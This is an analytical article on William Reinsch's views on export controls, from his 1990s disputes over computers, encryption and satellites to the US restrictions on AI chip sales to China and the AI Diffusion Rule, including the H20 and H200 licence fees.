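# William Reinsch on export controls for AI chips

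## Reinsch's career and the export control disputes of the 1990s

William Alan Reinsch is an American trade policy specialist who ran US export controls on commercial technology under President Clinton. He still occasionally writes about them for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Export controls forbid sending listed items abroad, or to listed buyers, without a government licence. In October 2022 the United States applied such controls to sales of advanced AI chips to China, and much of the debate since then repeats arguments that Reinsch and his critics made to Congress in the 1990s about computers, encryption and satellites.

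According to CSIS, Reinsch worked on Capitol Hill from 1973 to 1993, mostly as senior legislative assistant to Senator John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, and then to Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, a West Virginia Democrat. He later served in the Clinton administration as under secretary of commerce for export administration. He headed the Bureau of Export Administration, renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002, which writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. For the next 15 years he led the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association that represents multinational companies on trade and tax. From 2001 to 2016 he also sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He came to CSIS from the Stimson Center, another think tank, to take the Scholl Chair in International Business. John Hamre,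 the CSIS president who welcomed him, had defended the Clinton encryption policy alongside him while deputy secretary of defense.

CSIS (2025) named the economist Philip Luck to succeed Reinsch in the chair on January 13, 2025. One of Reinsch's bylines later that year still listed him as the chair's holder, and "emeritus" appears only from August. He retired from CSIS on March 29, 2026, but still writes his column as a non-resident senior adviser. CSIS's page *William Alan Reinsch* lists new columns up to November 24, 2026.

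Several of these posts tie him to companies with a stake in looser rules. At the trade council he campaigned for open markets and against unilateral sanctions, according to the Inter-American Dialogue's profile, *William Alan Reinsch*. He was already a senior adviser at the law firm Kelley Drye & Warren when he joined CSIS. CSIS takes corporate money. Its donor list puts the chip designer Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association, IBM and the chipmaker Infineon in the $50,000 to $99,999 band, and also includes Samsung. Reinsch made the core of his case to Congress in 1998, before he worked for either the trade council or CSIS, but he was then speaking for an administration with a policy to defend.

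### How a licence decision works

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its performance, the destination country, the end user and the intended use. The January 1996 rules for computer exports combined these factors. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, explained the rules at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, published as *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3, which included China and Russia, had two thresholds, or performance levels above which an export needed a licence. Every sale above 7,000 MTOPS needed one. From 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, a sale to a weapons laboratory needed a licence, but a sale to a civilian buyer did not.

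The exporter had to work out which case applied. GAO considered this a weakness, because civilian and military buyers in China can be very hard to tell apart.

Commerce issues export licences but does not decide on applications alone. An executive order of December 1995 let the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency review any application they wished. An agency that objected could appeal through a series of committees and finally to the president. No agency had a veto, but any of them could block approval until the president ruled on its objection. Disputes almost never went that far. Reinsch (1998), in *Commerce Department Satellite Export Controls*, told senators that perhaps 5 per cent of cases involved a disagreement that went as high as assistant secretary, and that no case in the Clinton years had reached a cabinet secretary. After delivery,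 US officials may visit the buyer to check that the item is where it should be. GAO noted that these visits generally confirm where a computer is but not what it is being used for.

### Computers

In 1993 the government counted any machine of 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. Five years later the average desktop PC was faster than that. The administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 and introduced the tiered system in 1996, and license applications for high-performance computers fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997. Approvals fell from 395 to 42 over the same period.

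The 1996 rules relied on a Stanford University study that Commerce and Defense had commissioned. According to the study, computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and those of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. American computers were then found in Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes, and IBM's East European subsidiary paid $8.5 million over the Russian sales. Congress responded by requiring exporters to give Commerce ten days' notice of any sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and requiring Commerce to visit every such machine afterwards.

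GAO's auditors told the Senate in September 1998 that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its central claim. Foreign firms were not freely selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and American subsidiaries dominated the market. No one had worked out what China or Russia would do with the computers. The only completed assessment, on nuclear weapons, came more than two years after the rules changed and found that the Chinese, Indian and Pakistani programmes could benefit. Meanwhile, China had bought 77 of these machines in 21 months, all without an individual licence.

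Reinsch replied that GAO had found "the right answer to the wrong question". The auditors had asked whether foreign companies made comparable computers in quantity. He wanted to know about what he called controllability, meaning whether a licence could keep a computer from a determined buyer. He said a weapons programme needed four or five machines, maybe ten, and could get them second-hand. His staff had found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering them online. He also said the thing to watch was the chip, not the computer. He had brought a new IBM chip, smaller than his fingernail, that by itself ran at well over 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which exporting a computer to China required notice to his bureau.

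Reinsch also argued that computers were "not a choke point" for making weapons. The tanks, aircraft and missiles in the US arsenal were developed on computers rated below 1,000 MTOPS, and Reinsch (1998), in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, ranked software skill, manufacturing technique and good test data well ahead of raw speed. He further argued that the Pentagon's supply of the best machines depended on foreign sales, because exports brought in roughly half of US computer companies' revenue and the military accounted for less than a tenth of their business. These two arguments are somewhat in tension. If fast computers are vital to the Pentagon for electronic warfare, they are presumably useful to the Chinese army too, even if designing a tank doesn't require one.

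Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had first asked what it could control, and only then what the security effects would be. To explain why, he told the subcommittee about a man so tired of the film *Titanic* that he printed T-shirts reading "It sank. Get over it." The comparison holds only if controls do nothing at all, and Reinsch himself granted that the Cold War rules had kept large machines that needed the maker's support out of Soviet hands. He also had little evidence for his warning about lost sales. GAO had asked exporters whether they had lost a sale because of the new notice requirement, and none could give an example. Reinsch knew of no specific case either, though he pointed out that agencies objected to about 15 per cent of notices and that many of those companies then gave up.

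The heaviest attack came from a House select committee of five Republicans and four Democrats, chaired by Christopher Cox, which unanimously approved its report, *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999). The committee found that China had virtually no high-performance computers in 1996 and more than 600 American ones by the end of 1998. It judged that China was using such machines for nuclear weapons work and that Washington had no effective way to check. The committee was less sure how useful the machines were. Full three-dimensional modelling of a warhead takes a million MTOPS or more, far beyond anything on sale to China without a licence. The members called the value of machines between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS "unclear", but thought they might help China fit stolen designs to its missiles.

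The thresholds rose anyway. In July 1999 the administration raised the civilian limit for tier 3 from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS and set a military limit of 6,500, according to CCIA, the computer industry's trade association. Early in 2000 the White House announced that it would lift controls on all computers below 12,300 MTOPS for every country except "terrorist and rogue nations", as CCIA (2000) had lobbied it to do. That December, GAO agreed with much of Reinsch's view. It concluded that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure and that the control system was ineffective because other countries could now link inexpensive machines into powerful clusters. Reinsch was therefore right that the controls could not work, but GAO's finding does not settle whether the exported computers did any harm.

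### Encryption

Reinsch mostly defended the controls on encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and longer keys, measured in bits, are harder to break. Until 1996 the State Department licensed nearly all encryption as a weapon and generally approved commercial products for export only if they used 40-bit keys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That October Clinton moved commercial encryption to Reinsch's bureau. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a spare key that the authorities could obtain, within two years. Companies complained that strong foreign products were already on sale, and privacy groups worried about who would hold the spare keys. By the end of 1998 the administration had stopped requiring the promise for 56-bit products and let banks,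 insurers, hospitals and online merchants buy stronger ones.

Some senators wanted to go faster. Their bill, the PROTECT Act, would have created a board that could free any generally available encryption product from export controls, and would have made products automatically eligible for export if the government had not ruled within 15 days. Reinsch (1999) opposed the bill in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* on June 10, 1999. He said that availability was one factor among several and that Congress should not put it above national security and public safety. He also noted that the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed the previous December to make mass-market encryption above 64 bits subject to review. He thought controls had little chance of working without other countries' cooperation.

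Nine months earlier he had told a different set of senators that wide availability largely settled whether to control computer exports. The difference is defensible, since strong encryption directly stops police and intelligence agencies from reading messages, while a fast computer only helps a weapons designer somewhat. But on September 16, 1999 the administration relaxed its encryption policy, announcing that companies could export encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to non-government users everywhere except seven states that it said sponsored terrorism. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), held to announce the change, Attorney General Janet Reno conceded that "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption" as a result. A reporter asked Hamre what had changed since he told Congress that such an outcome would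 be dangerous. Hamre answered that the bills would have abolished technical review and reporting after export, and the new policy kept both. The final rules, issued in January 2000, were looser still, after companies and privacy groups criticized the draft.

### Satellites and China

The satellite dispute went worse for Reinsch. Since 1988 the United States had allowed Chinese rockets to launch American-built satellites, because there were too few American launchers to meet demand. The dispute was over whether the State Department, which handles arms exports, or the Commerce Department should license the satellite exports. The first Bush administration moved licensing for about half of commercial communications satellites to Commerce in 1992, and Clinton moved the rest in 1996.

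Reinsch defended the change in September 1998, arguing that the old dividing line no longer made sense. State kept control of any satellite that exceeded one of nine technical limits, such as those on antenna size and on passing data directly to another satellite, and ordinary mobile-phone satellites now exceeded both. The United States was also the only country that licensed communications satellites as weapons. He said Commerce licences carried the same safeguards as State's: a sealed container, a Defense Department monitor at launches and technical meetings, and a separate State licence before anyone discussed a failed launch with the Chinese.

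The House Select Committee found that two manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped Chinese engineers work out why rockets had crashed in the 1990s, without the required licences, and that the rockets became more reliable as a result. China's space rockets and long-range missiles come from the same family. The committee blamed Commerce for part of this, because a Commerce official had wrongly cleared one Hughes analysis for release in 1995, and for almost three years Commerce licences had not required Defense monitors at launches. It also concluded that companies cannot police themselves when they profit from the sale but not from security.

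Reinsch answered that the 1995 analysis contained only information that an earlier licence already covered. A review he ordered in 1998 found no risk to national security, but it also found that Commerce should have sent the matter to State first, which was the procedural part of the committee's charge. The committee was cautious about the effect on missiles, writing that the advice "may" help future designs or had the "potential" to.

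Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department before the facts were certain. The change took effect on March 15, 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and its new owner Boeing for $32 million.

Reinsch returned to the Senate on June 7, 2000, to argue that the transfer had backfired (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls*, 2000). US satellite exports had fallen from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999, he said, and the industry put the American share of the world market at 52 per cent, down from 73. He gave the example of a German manufacturer that used American plastic film in a satellite. Because the film was on the US munitions list, any sale of the whole satellite needed American permission, so the manufacturer looked for European film. Reinsch blamed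 the new rules for only "some" of the decline, which was sensible because he had little more than a year of figures. Still, this is better evidence of harm from strict controls than anything he had offered on computers.

### The dilemma Reinsch drew from these disputes

Reinsch has set out the general lesson in two CSIS columns, *Export Controls* in 2025 and *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* in mid-2026. Under-controlling, he argues, does obvious harm by letting adversaries obtain technology that strengthens their military. Over-controlling, his term for controls that are too strict, does less obvious harm by cutting off the revenue that high-tech companies need to develop their next products. This problem is worst with China, which he describes as both their best customer and their biggest threat. Over-controlling also pushes buyers towards foreign alternatives and gives other countries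 a reason to build them. The alternatives may be inferior, but buyers will accept them if they cannot get the American product.

He names computers, satellites and encryption among the cases where this has happened before. Encryption is a surprising example, given the side he argued in June 1999. The old argument for allowing encryption exports was that if foreigners were determined to buy encryption, it was better that they buy American products. Reinsch has also noticed that the White House adviser David Sacks made the same argument for AI chips in 2025.

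Reinsch thinks over-controlling exports does a lot of damage, but he opposes selling to everyone because of leakage. Controlled goods reach forbidden users through careless sellers, front companies and smugglers, whatever the rules say. In 1998 leakage was his reason for giving up on controls over mid-range computers. By 2026 he thought it had mattered little while the United States had no close rival, but could matter a great deal now that China is close behind in AI. He therefore rejects the positions of both the hawks, who assume American technology will always be the best, and the doves, who want to "flood the zone" by selling it so widely that it becomes the world standard.

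Reinsch objects to how the word "could" is used in the debate. Those who favour a control argue that something terrible could happen without it. Their opponents reply that the chance is close to zero. Reinsch says the opponents often lose because the chance is not zero and nobody can promise that it is.

He is right that this is a bad way to decide. A control is worth having if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs, which depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of the risk the control would remove. Saying that a harm "could" happen establishes only that its likelihood is above zero. Reinsch's argument about computers concerned how much risk a control removes, since an ineffective control prevents no harm, however frightening the threat. But avoiding even a very small chance of helping someone build better nuclear weapons may be worth a lot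 of lost sales, so pointing out that the chance is small does not settle the question. Reinsch also relied on a possibility that nobody could rule out when he warned the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in 1998 that if Congress shut American companies out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European rivals would be competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months. The obvious alternative to trading possibilities was a proper study of what buyers in countries of concern would do with the machines. GAO had asked for one, but the administration had loosened the rules without it.

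Reinsch does not claim to have solved the dilemma. He compares technological competition to a marathon, which a runner can win only by running faster (out-innovating a rival) or by tripping the other guy (denying the rival technology). He thinks running faster "has always been the better answer". Officials must still decide on licence applications, and he recommends judging them case by case and country by country, as his old bureau did.

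## Controls on chip sales to China, from the 2022 rules to paid licences

On October 7, 2022, BIS issued rules blocking Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, from selling their best products to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explained at the time. The rules also covered chip-design software, the equipment for making advanced chips, and the skilled people who design chips and keep the machines running. The aim was to keep China from buying or making such chips. BIS also changed how it adds companies to the Entity List, which names foreign buyers to whom exports need a licence, because listed companies kept reappearing as shell companies with new names.

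According to Reinsch, the rules at first affected less than 1 per cent of the chips on sale. But BIS had set a fixed threshold, which he pointed out catches more products every year. The Clinton administration, by contrast, had kept raising its computer thresholds as the technology improved.

Nvidia quickly modified its A100 and H100 chips for the Chinese market to stay under the 2022 limits, and firms such as Alibaba and Tencent bought the resulting A800 and H800. BIS concluded that these slightly weaker chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. In October 2023 BIS brought the A800 and H800 under control, along with some gaming chips and slower data-centre chips, because AI developers train models on large clusters and can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. It also extended the controls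 to 43 more countries through which chips might reach China.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change of aim three weeks before the 2022 rules. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Reinsch took this speech and a second one in October to mean that the administration would actively degrade China's military capabilities. That goes a little beyond the September speech, in which Sullivan spoke of degrading the battlefield capabilities of adversaries in general, just after describing sanctions on Russia. But the rules fit Reinsch's reading fairly well, and CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* also judged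 that they were meant to degrade the chipmaking China already had.

### Why Reinsch thought the old policy had "run out of gas"

Reinsch had helped create the policy that Sullivan was abandoning, and he defended its record in his October 2022 CSIS column *Export Control*. He argued that selling older technology to China had earned American companies money to develop their next products and had given China less reason to develop its own. But for more than a year he had been suggesting that the policy may have "run out of gas". In his view, Xi Jinping had chosen technological independence anyway, and worsening relations and American sanctions had sped this up. If that is right, selling still brings in revenue but does much less to discourage China from developing its own technology.

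In a second CSIS column, about two months after the new rules came out, Reinsch described his feelings about them as mixed. He saw some truth in the complaint that American companies had sold China the rope to hang them with, but replied that the exports had also helped American industry develop. He added that China had made many of its gains through theft, which would have happened under any policy.

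Reinsch also expected civil-military fusion, the Chinese doctrine that civilian companies should support the military when called on, to lead to a return to the broad controls of the Cold War. He concluded that China no longer had any reliable end users. This conclusion undermines the computer rules he had once run, which were stricter for military buyers than for civilian ones. The doctrine doesn't show how often companies actually help the military, and Reinsch gave no cases. But exporters can't easily apply such rules if they can't tell which customers will be called on. Rather than return to broad controls, BIS mostly kept adding companies to the Entity List, including 136 Chinese firms in December 2024.

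Reinsch was surprised that the administration had announced the rules before bringing in Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Without them, China could buy from their companies what American ones could no longer sell. He guessed that they would cooperate tacitly, without the open agreement Washington wanted. This was too pessimistic for at least some of them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that similar controls abroad followed a major diplomatic effort.

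Reinsch expected the controls to reduce sales to China by $4–6 billion, mostly in manufacturing equipment, but said the effect on investment in new products was hard to predict. He was more certain that China would speed up its own development. He also worried that companies in other countries would "design out" American parts, as satellite makers had done after 1999, so that American rules would not apply to their products. In East Asia Forum's *US chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023), he and his colleague Emily Benson conceded that no country could yet make chips or equipment entirely without American technology, but added that the short run in this industry lasts only a few years.

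Judging by its share price, Nvidia was not short of money for research under the controls. The price rose more than 1,300 per cent between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and its peak in October 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). It has fallen a long way since. The effect on equipment makers is less clear, because they depend on China for about 40 per cent of their sales.

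### Evidence from chip-design software

Reinsch took up the second cost in October 2025 in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, written with Altynay Junusova, a former CSIS intern (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025). The paper examines the software that engineers use to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip and to check that a factory can make the design. It draws on market data, industry reports and expert opinion, goes through the American rules one by one, and includes case studies of Huawei and of Empyrean, China's largest supplier of design software. The equipment makers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation and a trade body for the chip-design industry paid for the work.

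Three companies dominate this market: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Reinsch and Junusova give figures from about 70 to over 80 per cent for their combined share of Chinese sales, down from about 90 per cent a few years earlier. Empyrean had 6 per cent in 2024. Chinese tools cover about 70 per cent of design software categories but do not yet form a complete set. Chinese suppliers spend about $270 million a year on research, out of a world total of about $4.6 billion. Experts cited in the study doubt that China will have leading tools within the next decade.

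The controls on chip design software also have gaps. In August 2022 the United States and its partners restricted software for designing the newest type of transistor. Suppliers removed the features for designing that transistor and kept selling the rest of the software. Huawei had already bought ten-year licences for tools that can design chips down to the 7-nanometre generation, several generations behind the best. It can keep using them, but without updates or technical support.

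Reinsch and Junusova write that export controls have accelerated the design-out of American technology and that this threatens American leadership. Their numbers support this only weakly. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rose from 6.24 per cent in 2018 to 11.5 per cent in 2020, and then only to 12.5 per cent in 2022, so most of the measured rise came before the 2022 rules. The sanctions on Huawei, which began in 2019, may explain some of it, but so may the subsidies that China had been paying to design firms since the 1990s. The study doesn't estimate what would have happened without controls. Overall, it finds that, in chip design, shortages of skilled workers and poor enforcement of the controls threaten the American economy more than design-out does. This finding is notable because Reinsch has warned about design-out for 25 years and industry paid for the study.

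### The H20 and the 15 per cent payment

After the October 2023 rules, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fall below the new threshold. The Trump administration prohibited its export but in August 2025 agreed to license it and a similar AMD chip if the two companies paid the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales.

The chip did not surprise Reinsch. In his CSIS column *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, he recalled that the United States put tariffs on Japanese motorcycles with engines over 700 cubic centimetres in 1983, and that 695 cc motorcycles were on the market within months. Any threshold gives manufacturers a reason to build just below it. But the comparison suits the A800 better than the H20. Losing 5 cc barely changes a motorcycle, and BIS thought the first modified chips were similarly close to the originals. The 2023 threshold forced Nvidia to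 give up more performance. The later H200, which is not Nvidia's best chip either, is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. A threshold can therefore still be effective if BIS sets it low enough, even though manufacturers will design chips to fall just under it.

He thought the payment was a much bigger problem, and probably illegal, because the Constitution forbids any tax on articles "exported from any State". Reinsch considered two arguments that the ban might not apply. The first is that the companies would pay a share of revenue and not a set amount per chip, but he doubted that the courts would care. The case law supports him. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government set it as a percentage of the cargo's value, which made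 it a tax and not a fee for a service. The second argument is more promising for the government, because many of the chips are made in Taiwan and go to China from there, so they never leave an American state.

His statutory objection is stronger, because it applies wherever the chip comes from. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The administration could say that it was charging for the sales, but that differs little from charging for the applications if the companies got their licences by promising to pay. As Reinsch noted, the practical difficulty is finding a plaintiff. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious ones, but they had agreed to the deal.

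The ethics of the deal bothered him most. He called it a shakedown, and said it signalled to the world that American national security was for sale and that big companies could buy the regulation they wanted. The argument behind this is that if the H20 is too dangerous to sell to China, giving the Treasury 15 per cent doesn't make it any safer, and if it is safe, the companies shouldn't have to pay for permission. The idea that the public deserves a share of the profit from a risk it bears could justify a tax passed by Congress, but hardly a price that the president negotiates with two companies.

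The Chinese government then barred the H20 and told local firms to buy Huawei's chips.

### The H200 licences and the 25 per cent tariff

On December 8, 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-most advanced AI chip, for a 25 per cent fee, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Sullivan called the decision "nuts", as quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the sales but opposed the fee. It argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that exports would take money from Chinese competitors and pay for American research, and that the fee undermined these benefits. Reinsch's argument about revenue supports the same objection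 to the fee.

The administration had by now found a better legal form for the charge. On January 13, 2026, BIS issued a rule letting companies apply for H200 licences case by case, and the next day Trump put a 25 per cent import tariff on the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, concluded in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the two measures together amount to an export fee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Technology restrictions have become a central instrument of economic statecraft*, the licences require the chips to pass through the United States for independent testing before they go to China. The government can therefore charge an import tariff on them, which the Constitution does not forbid. But the chips then leave for China from an American state, so if a court decided that the tariff was an export tax in disguise, the government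 could no longer argue that they were exported from Taiwan.

Reinsch does not appear to have written a column on the H200 licences or the tariff. His ethical objection still largely applies, since the president again approved a sale and took a share of it, but his statutory objection is harder to apply to a tariff that importers pay at the border.

The new rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, the think tank Institute for Progress estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Chinese technology companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. But their government objected, and by mid-May none had been sold to a Chinese company, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who holds Reinsch's old job at Commerce, told Congress that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping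 powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler had been pressing BIS staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25 and then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not let them in. Nvidia did not say why it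 had stopped or whether it would start again.

Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba. In June 2026 the Pentagon identified Alibaba as a Chinese military company, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies cited in arguing against the sales (FDD (2026)). The case illustrates what Reinsch had said in 2022 about reliable end users. Attitudes in Congress have since hardened. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China the door "must be slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, attacked the administration for allowing the sales (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

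### Whether the controls slow China

In the H20 column, Reinsch said both sides of the debate were wrong, because neither denying China American technology nor "flooding the zone" with it would change China's plans.

He has been proved right about selling. The United States offered China two chips, and the Chinese government barred the first and kept most of the second out of the mainland, even though Chinese companies wanted them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise found that the H200 policy did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own chips.

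The evidence on denial is more mixed. China adopted its national chip policy in 2014, years before the controls, so they can't have caused it, but they may have sped it up. Reinsch said in 2022 that they certainly would, which is slightly at odds with his later claim that denial won't change China's plans. CSIS has published analyses on both sides. One holds that the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. Another, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, replies that China made its greatest progress in sectors with no export controls. This is a good point against the idea that controls are the main spur, but a limited one, because the United States controls the technologies that are hardest to copy, and China would probably have advanced more slowly in those anyway.

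A more basic reply to Reinsch is that controls can work without changing China's plans, by limiting how much computing power China has while it carries them out. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, makes this case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, arguing that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that China faces a large shortfall. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites reports that the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment and able to make only limited numbers of usable chips. The H200 orders are also evidence of a shortfall, because companies wouldn't try to buy two million foreign chips against their government's wishes if they could get enough good ones at home.

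The Chinese government's refusal to let the chips in is harder to interpret. It looks more like an attempt to protect Chinese chipmakers than a sign that the shortage isn't serious, because the government let companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, where they can presumably still use it.

The best evidence on the other side is an estimate of how many chips China can now make. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can almost certainly produce millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip. If they are right, the shortage may not last. But a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce worldwide and which the United States has restricted since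 December 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres themselves want the United States and its allies to extend controls to the older machines and the servicing that keeps them running.

Reinsch's claim about China's plans therefore looks mostly right, but it doesn't show that denying China chips fails. In his 2022 columns, he called the rules a gamble that would succeed in the short run and could leave the United States weaker in the long run. The short-run prediction has held up reasonably well, apart from smuggled chips and the year in which Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 freely. There is still little evidence for the long-run prediction. American companies have lost sales in China, but the Chinese government has shown that it would have blocked many of those sales anyway.

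## The AI Diffusion Rule and chip sales to the Gulf

Limits on direct sales to China do little good if Chinese companies can get the same chips in other countries. In its last days, the Biden administration tried to prevent this by controlling sales of advanced AI chips worldwide. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The same month, it agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have millions of AI chips, a decision Reinsch criticized.

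### How the rule worked

BIS sorted countries into three tiers. The first consisted of 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and most of Western Europe, and companies based there could use as many chips as they liked within those countries, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The third tier contained countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and BIS would normally refuse any sale to them. Almost all other countries, including Switzerland, Israel and Yemen, were in the second tier.

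BIS capped the total computing power that each second-tier country could import through 2027 at the equivalent of 49,901 H100s, the Nvidia chip that was then the industry standard. A buyer could get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence by notifying BIS, and these small orders did not count towards the national cap. A company that wanted more could apply for approved status, which would let it accumulate up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. To qualify, it had to meet strict security standards, show that it was reducing its dependence on Chinese suppliers, and satisfy four government departments. A country could also get its cap raised by reaching an understanding with Washington, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

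A Malaysian cloud company that wanted Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, each of which counted as nearly four H100s, could buy about 450 by notifying BIS. An order for 10,000 would need a licence and use about three-quarters of Malaysia's allowance, leaving some 3,200 chips for all other buyers in the country until 2028. An order for 20,000 would exceed the national cap, so the company would first need approved status. Getting that status could be difficult and expensive if, like many companies in second-tier countries, it had built its data centres with cheap Chinese networking equipment.

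A separate route would let American companies build data centres across the second tier with a single approval, but they would have to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. Oracle, which planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, would probably have exceeded the 7 per cent limit.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, because a chip limit is less useful if someone can train a model abroad and send a copy to China. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training calculations, about ten times as many as for GPT-4. Developers who published their weights were exempt.

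The tiers resemble those of the 1996 computer rules. Those rules were based on how powerful each machine was, not how many a country bought, so buyers could get around them by clustering cheap machines. The Diffusion Rule was based on total computing power instead.

### The case for and against the caps

Sullivan, still national security adviser, said the rule would make it hard for competitors to evade the controls through smuggling and remote access, as Fortune (2025) reported. The caps would help even if BIS was bad at catching smugglers, because a country with few spare chips has few to divert. Supporters could also point out that more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in first-tier countries. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Anthropic competes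 with Chinese AI developers, so it stood to gain from the rule.

Nvidia, which had a lot to lose, said the rule would "do nothing to enhance US security", according to Dawn (2025). Reinsch's colleagues at CSIS had more detailed objections. They expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, and thought that second-tier countries might gradually build an alternative to American technology. The exemption for published weights would encourage these countries to adopt open models, and China contributed more of those than any other country. The caps would also become more restrictive over time. AI hardware performance doubles about every 1.9 years, so a country with a fixed allowance of computing power would fall further behind the leaders each year.

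The caps would probably have reduced smuggling, but most of the buyers they restricted had no intention of reselling anything to China. Whether the caps were worthwhile depends a lot on how fast AI progresses. The CSIS analysts allowed that offending these countries might be acceptable if artificial general intelligence was only two or three years away. If it was further off, the United States would face the consequences of offending them for longer.

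Reinsch does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI Diffusion Rule, and his general views give reasons both for and against it. He favours judging exports country by country, which the rule's tiers did roughly. But he complained in 2022 that a fixed threshold catches more products every year, and a fixed cap like the rule's has much the same problem.

### Withdrawal, repeal and replacement

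On May 13, 2025, Kessler told BIS officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised to repeal the rule formally and issue a replacement.

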